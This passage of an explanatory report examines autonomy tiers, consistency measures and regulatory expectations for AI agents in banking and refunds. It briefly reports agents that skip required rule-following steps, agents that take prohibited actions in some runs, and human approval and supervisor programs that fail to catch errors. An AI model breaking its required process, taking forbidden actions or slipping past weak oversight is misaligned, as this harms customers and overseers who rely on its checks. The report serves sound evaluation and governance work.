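Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable, so a higher tier isn't always more dangerous. At the refund desk, the safe state could be leaving the claim unpaid in the clerk's queue.

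### When approval is a formality

An agent qualifies as T2 only if the people who approve its actions really check them. If the approval log shows that they accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, regardless of its settings. The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Amazon, which sells agents, has the same concern.

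Two arrangements that the airline would describe as human approval can allow very different amounts of harm. Suppose the refund agent gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. A clerk who catches 80% of the errors lets four through, while one who catches 10% lets 18 through.

A log doesn't always show whether a clerk is reviewing carefully. If the agent is right 99% of the time, careful and careless clerks will both accept about 99% of its rulings. As the agent improves, the log becomes less informative and the clerk probably becomes less attentive. An agent that has become very consistent at T2 may therefore be working at T3 before anyone has decided to promote it.

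Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Software would block the planted proposals from taking effect. If a clerk catches all of 30 planted errors, the rule of three puts the share they miss at no more than about 10%. But planting errors makes mistakes more common than usual, which may make the clerk more alert. The draft's open questions include whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work, and how quickly or how often a reviewer has to act before the review counts as real.

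### Floors, assurance and expiry

A floor is a minimum that good results elsewhere can't offset. The bank sets its floors before it runs the tests, and failing a safety floor blocks the Profile, however well the agent does on average.

*CXBench* (2026) gives a reason to set more than one minimum threshold. It tests customer-service agents in regulated industries and scores the outcome separately from the process the rules require. In banking, agents reached the right outcome in 94% of runs, but they also followed the required process in only 6%. These agents would have passed a threshold for outcomes alone, despite nearly always breaking the rules. They might also have passed a consistency threshold, since an agent can skip the same identity check every time.

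The evidence for a Profile comes in three levels. At level 1, the bank compiles the Profile from documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs it. At level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Only levels 2 and 3 can include measured consistency, so a level 1 Profile could describe an agent as T4 even if nobody has tested its consistency.

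Each of the four parts of the boundary gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. If an assessor has verified the refund agent's permitted actions and controls but the airline has only asserted the autonomy tier, the whole Profile is level 1. This stops a bank from using strong evidence about access controls to make up for weak evidence about human approval. A separate label marks agents that an independent assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios. Those results allow comparisons between banks but add no assurance about how the agent behaves in a bank's own systems.

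A Profile also expires. It has a fixed period of validity, one month in both of the draft's worked examples, and a list of changes that void it early. These include:

- a new operational design domain
- a class of action with more serious consequences
- the removal of a critical control
- new access or a new way for agents to delegate work
- a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour

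Some smaller changes require only a partial retest. In one example, a vendor releases a new version of the model behind a bank's payment agent, and the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The list works only if the bank hears about the change, and the earlier cases of silent updates show that it might not.

Banks increasingly build agents on shared internal platforms. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one such platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform, which sets the highest tier that any agent on it can have. If the platform's claim fails, every Profile that relies on it is void. This rule accounts for shared faults that an agent's own consistency test could miss, such as an access template that gives thousands of agents too many permissions.

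### Consistency as one measure among several

Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs, and more of them when results vary or mistakes are more serious. The measures come largely from the Princeton work and include success across runs, consistency on equivalent inputs, rule compliance, attempts at prohibited actions and recognition of cases outside the agent's domain. The Profile reports each measure separately, with no combined score.

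Readers can therefore see a bad consistency result even when an agent does well on another measure. But a bad result doesn't block an agent unless the bank has set a floor for that measure, and neither of the draft's worked examples includes a floor for consistency. The draft also leaves open how often to repeat a test and which measures best predict real incidents. Without knowing which measures predict incidents, a bank has little basis for deciding how high to set a consistency floor.

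Repeated runs matter for the other floors as well. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents everyday office tasks that limit what they may decide, promise or share. The best agent, running on Astra 6.2, solved 84% of 94 tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% every time. It solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others, and on 16 of those, it did something the task prohibited in a failing run. A tester who ran one of these 16 tasks only once would have had a one-third to two-thirds chance of missing the violation.

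These results support a link between inconsistency and harm, at least for this agent, because half of the tasks it performed inconsistently included a prohibited action. They don't show that a more consistent agent would avoid such actions, since it might take them every time.

### The alert-triage agent

The draft's second worked example is an agent that helps a bank look for money laundering. The bank's software flags suspicious transactions, and an analyst normally reviews each alert and decides whether to close it or investigate further. The agent reviews each alert first and recommends what to do.

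| Part of the Profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | T2, with an analyst's approval before any decision on a case |
| Domain | Retail alerts for structuring and rapid movement of funds |
| Permitted actions | Read case data, analyse it, draft a narrative, recommend a decision |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with the authorities, contact a customer or third party, freeze an account, share customer data outside the case |
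| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change |

Structuring means splitting a large sum into smaller transactions to avoid a reporting limit. The Profile excludes other countries and other kinds of crime, such as terrorist financing and sanctions evasion.

The example sets four minimum requirements for the agent. It must not attempt a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, must not invent facts in a narrative, and must handle customer data correctly. Its ability to recognise cases outside its domain must also be above a "mandatory threshold", but the draft gives no number for that threshold.

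Suppose the bank requires a minimum level of consistency from the agent. At T2, the requirement would help somewhat, because an analyst sees only one run and can't tell whether another would have recommended the opposite. But the analyst can still reject a bad recommendation. The requirement would matter much more if the bank wanted to move the agent to T3 and let it close low-risk alerts alone, as a trade-surveillance agent does in the draft's list of tiers. Nobody would routinely review the closed alerts, so a wrong closure could hide a crime.

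The bank should set a separate consistency floor for alerts near the line between closing and investigating, because an average over all alerts can hide inconsistency on these. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test alerts are plainly innocent and the agent always recommends closing them. On the other 50, it recommends closure in half its runs. Two runs would then agree on 97.5% of alerts on average, which passes a floor of 95%, even though they agree on only half of the alerts that need judgement.

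The bank could also add a decision gate that lets the agent close an alert only when three runs all recommend closure. Suppose 100 alerts involve real crime, and the agent would close each of them in 20% of runs. It would close about 20 of them with one run per alert, and about one with the gate. The gate would also send more innocent alerts to analysts. For 100 innocent alerts that the agent would close in 80% of runs, the number sent to an analyst would rise from about 20 to about 49. The agent would still close any criminal case for which every run recommends closure, so the bank would also need analysts to check a random sample of closures.

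The bank should also vary how it presents the evidence. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) tested language models on detecting five kinds of market manipulation. When names that revealed each trader's role were removed, the models' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points because the models had relied partly on the names instead of the trades. Five identical runs with the names left in would not have revealed this. A simpler detector, trained on labelled examples of the same evidence, did better than the language models, so a bank may not need an agent for every part of this job.

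### Levels based on the user's role

A scale of autonomy can also start from the person. *Defining AI Agents* sorts existing scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role and define five levels:

1. The user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
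2. The user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it leads the work.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. The user is an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but can't otherwise intervene.

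*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts these levels.

A refund agent that asks the clerk to approve every payment would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but only T2 in Hsu and colleagues' Profile. The ratings differ because the scale describes how the user and the agent interact, while the Profile also covers what happens when the agent can't continue. At level 5 the user has only an emergency switch, whereas T4 requires a tested safe state, which is more useful to an airline that may have to stop a half-finished refund.

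Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and a change to its tools, model or surroundings could void the certificate. For the refund agent, a certificate would confirm that it asks for approval when it should. A consistency gate tries to assess whether the agent's rulings are good enough to do without approval, which the certificate would not establish.

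Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to a gate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its accuracy reaches a threshold *T*, it counts as level 5. If not, a user gives it increasing help in later rounds until it reaches *T*, and the amount of help determines its level. Feng and colleagues don't give a value for *T* or say how many times to run each task.

Without repeated runs, chance can determine which level an agent near the threshold gets. If *T* is 80% and an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 independent tasks, it reaches level 5 in about 58% of tests and a lower level in the rest. The test also fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less help to reach *T*. An airline could use the test to estimate how much help the agent needs, then decide separately how much freedom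 to give it.

### A vendor's scoring scheme

In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a scheme with numerical autonomy tiers, built on services that AWS sells. The scheme gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
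|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Anything, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. It moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50 actions. It moves down at once if its safety score falls below a separate floor, for which AWS gives no figure. Software outside the agent enforces the permissions, so the agent can't ignore them.

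The composite score makes the consistency requirement weak. An agent with full marks on everything else and zero for consistency scores 80, which is enough for T3. To enter T4, that agent needs a total of 96, so it must score at least 80 out of 100 for consistency. It can then stay in T4 until its total falls below 91, so its consistency can drop to 55. An airline that wanted consistency as a condition would need a separate minimum score for it, like the one for safety.

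AWS's consistency score measures how closely an agent's use of tools matches its past pattern, rather than whether repeated runs agree. A refund agent that calls the same three tools to approve one claim and refuse an identical one would score well. The score might fall when an agent correctly switches tools, such as after a storm cancels hundreds of flights.

Fifty actions is a small sample. Even if each action settled a whole claim, an agent that gets 1% of claims wrong would have a 61% chance of making no errors in the window. If a claim takes ten actions, the window covers only five claims. A good record at T1 is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle payments, because agents at that tier can't make any.

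The scheme's most useful idea for testing consistency is to insert made-up cases with known correct behaviour into live work. The airline could include the same case several times, in different words, and compare the results. AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no data on whether higher scores lead to less harm. The company is also applying earned autonomy in its own products. GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents* reports that a new security agent starts in a supervised "learn mode" and has to earn the right to act alone.

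*Soei*, the scheme for coding agents, is closer to the Profile in this respect. Several of its requirements for higher levels are only that a metric must meet a "target".

### How much two tests can differ

Any numerical gate depends on a measurement that gives about the same result when repeated. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) reports large differences between two nearly identical tests. For each question about UK financial rules, the agent could look up a rule, cite it, answer, or pass the question to a qualified person. Sarkar labelled in advance which tasks the agent should pass on.

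Both tests used the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same code, tasks, settings and random seed, but on different machines and possibly with different versions of some software. The untrained agent's task success was 0.25 in the first test and 0.12 in the second. Its escalation recall, the share of cases it handed off out of those it should have, was 1.0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

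These gaps look large because the test had only eight tasks. A success rate of 0.25 is two successes, and 0.12 is one. About a quarter of the tasks called for escalation, so the change in recall probably also came from a single task. With two successes in eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 65%. The study therefore can't show how much agents vary in general, and Sarkar presents it as a demonstration that such small tests are unreliable.

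With those results, a bank that required an escalation recall of 0.75 would still have approved the agent after the first test and rejected it after the second. Extra training to give better answers also appeared to have opposite effects, lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.5 in the first test and raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. A developer who had run only one test could have concluded that the training lowered recall or that it raised it, depending on the test.

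Sarkar's tests also expose a weakness in simple safety controls. A supervisor program was meant to block any answer that cited no rule, but it never intervened in either test, partly because the model cited a rule every time it answered. When the model should have passed on a question but didn't, it also rarely reached a final answer, so the program usually had nothing to check.

Larger tests can also give conflicting results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often an agent's results varied across repeated runs. With the same configuration, the agent running on Sonnet gave varying results on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of tests and on 46.0% of 50 tasks in another. The 50 tasks came from the original 87, and a random selection would be expected to include about 13 varying tasks instead of 23. The choice of tasks may explain some of the gap, but a bank that allowed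 variation on at most 30% of tasks would have passed the agent in the first set of tests and failed it in the second.

A bank can reduce this problem by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the floor, as the FDA's draft does for diagnostic accuracy. The bank should also repeat the whole test on another day and another machine before it raises the agent's tier, because an interval from one session doesn't capture differences between sessions.

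### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making consistency a legal duty. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

The article sets no threshold, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the system. Its wording concerns steady performance over time more than agreement between two runs. An agent that gets a different 5% of cases wrong each day might be consistent in this sense, because its accuracy stays the same. But an agent that always gives the same ruling when a case is rerun could still violate the article if its accuracy fell after an update or a change in its work.

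Technical standards could turn the article into specific tests. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original April 2025 deadline for these standards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties would start by December 2, 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they would start by August 2, 2028.

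*The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* (Graham, 2026), a software vendor's guide, lists five obligations in force for banks' agents in August 2026. Only one comes from the AI Act, the Article 50 duty to disclose the use of AI, so Article 15 isn't on the list.

Many agents would be outside Article 15 in any case. Airline refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The alert-triage agent probably isn't covered either, since the list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Hsu and colleagues add that the Act requires human oversight but doesn't define a scale of autonomy or measure the reliability of a particular deployed agent.

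### US and UK regulators

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued SR 26-2, new guidance on how banks should manage model risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk management for those systems, so it sets no threshold for agents. The guidance could cover the statistical model that raises an alert at a bank but not the agent that recommends closing it.

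Hsu and colleagues say this gives banks more flexibility but leaves them without clear expectations from supervisors. They offer the Profile to fill that gap. Supervisors could use it to compare agents across banks, though two banks with the same tier and floors on paper might have chosen very different numbers.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a model that checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. Hsu and colleagues describe it as more prescriptive about controls during operation than their own scheme. Such checks can stop a payment above a limit, but they don't measure whether the agent would make the same decision again.

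On October 30, 2026, four UK regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued a joint statement through the DRCF, the forum in which they cooperate. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers, and what the regulators are doing. Its summary does not mention a consistency threshold. On November 16, the four regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from companies that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

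The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, followed with its own expectations for financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice. Even with limits on what an agent may do for a customer, a firm would still have to test whether two customers with the same request get the same result.
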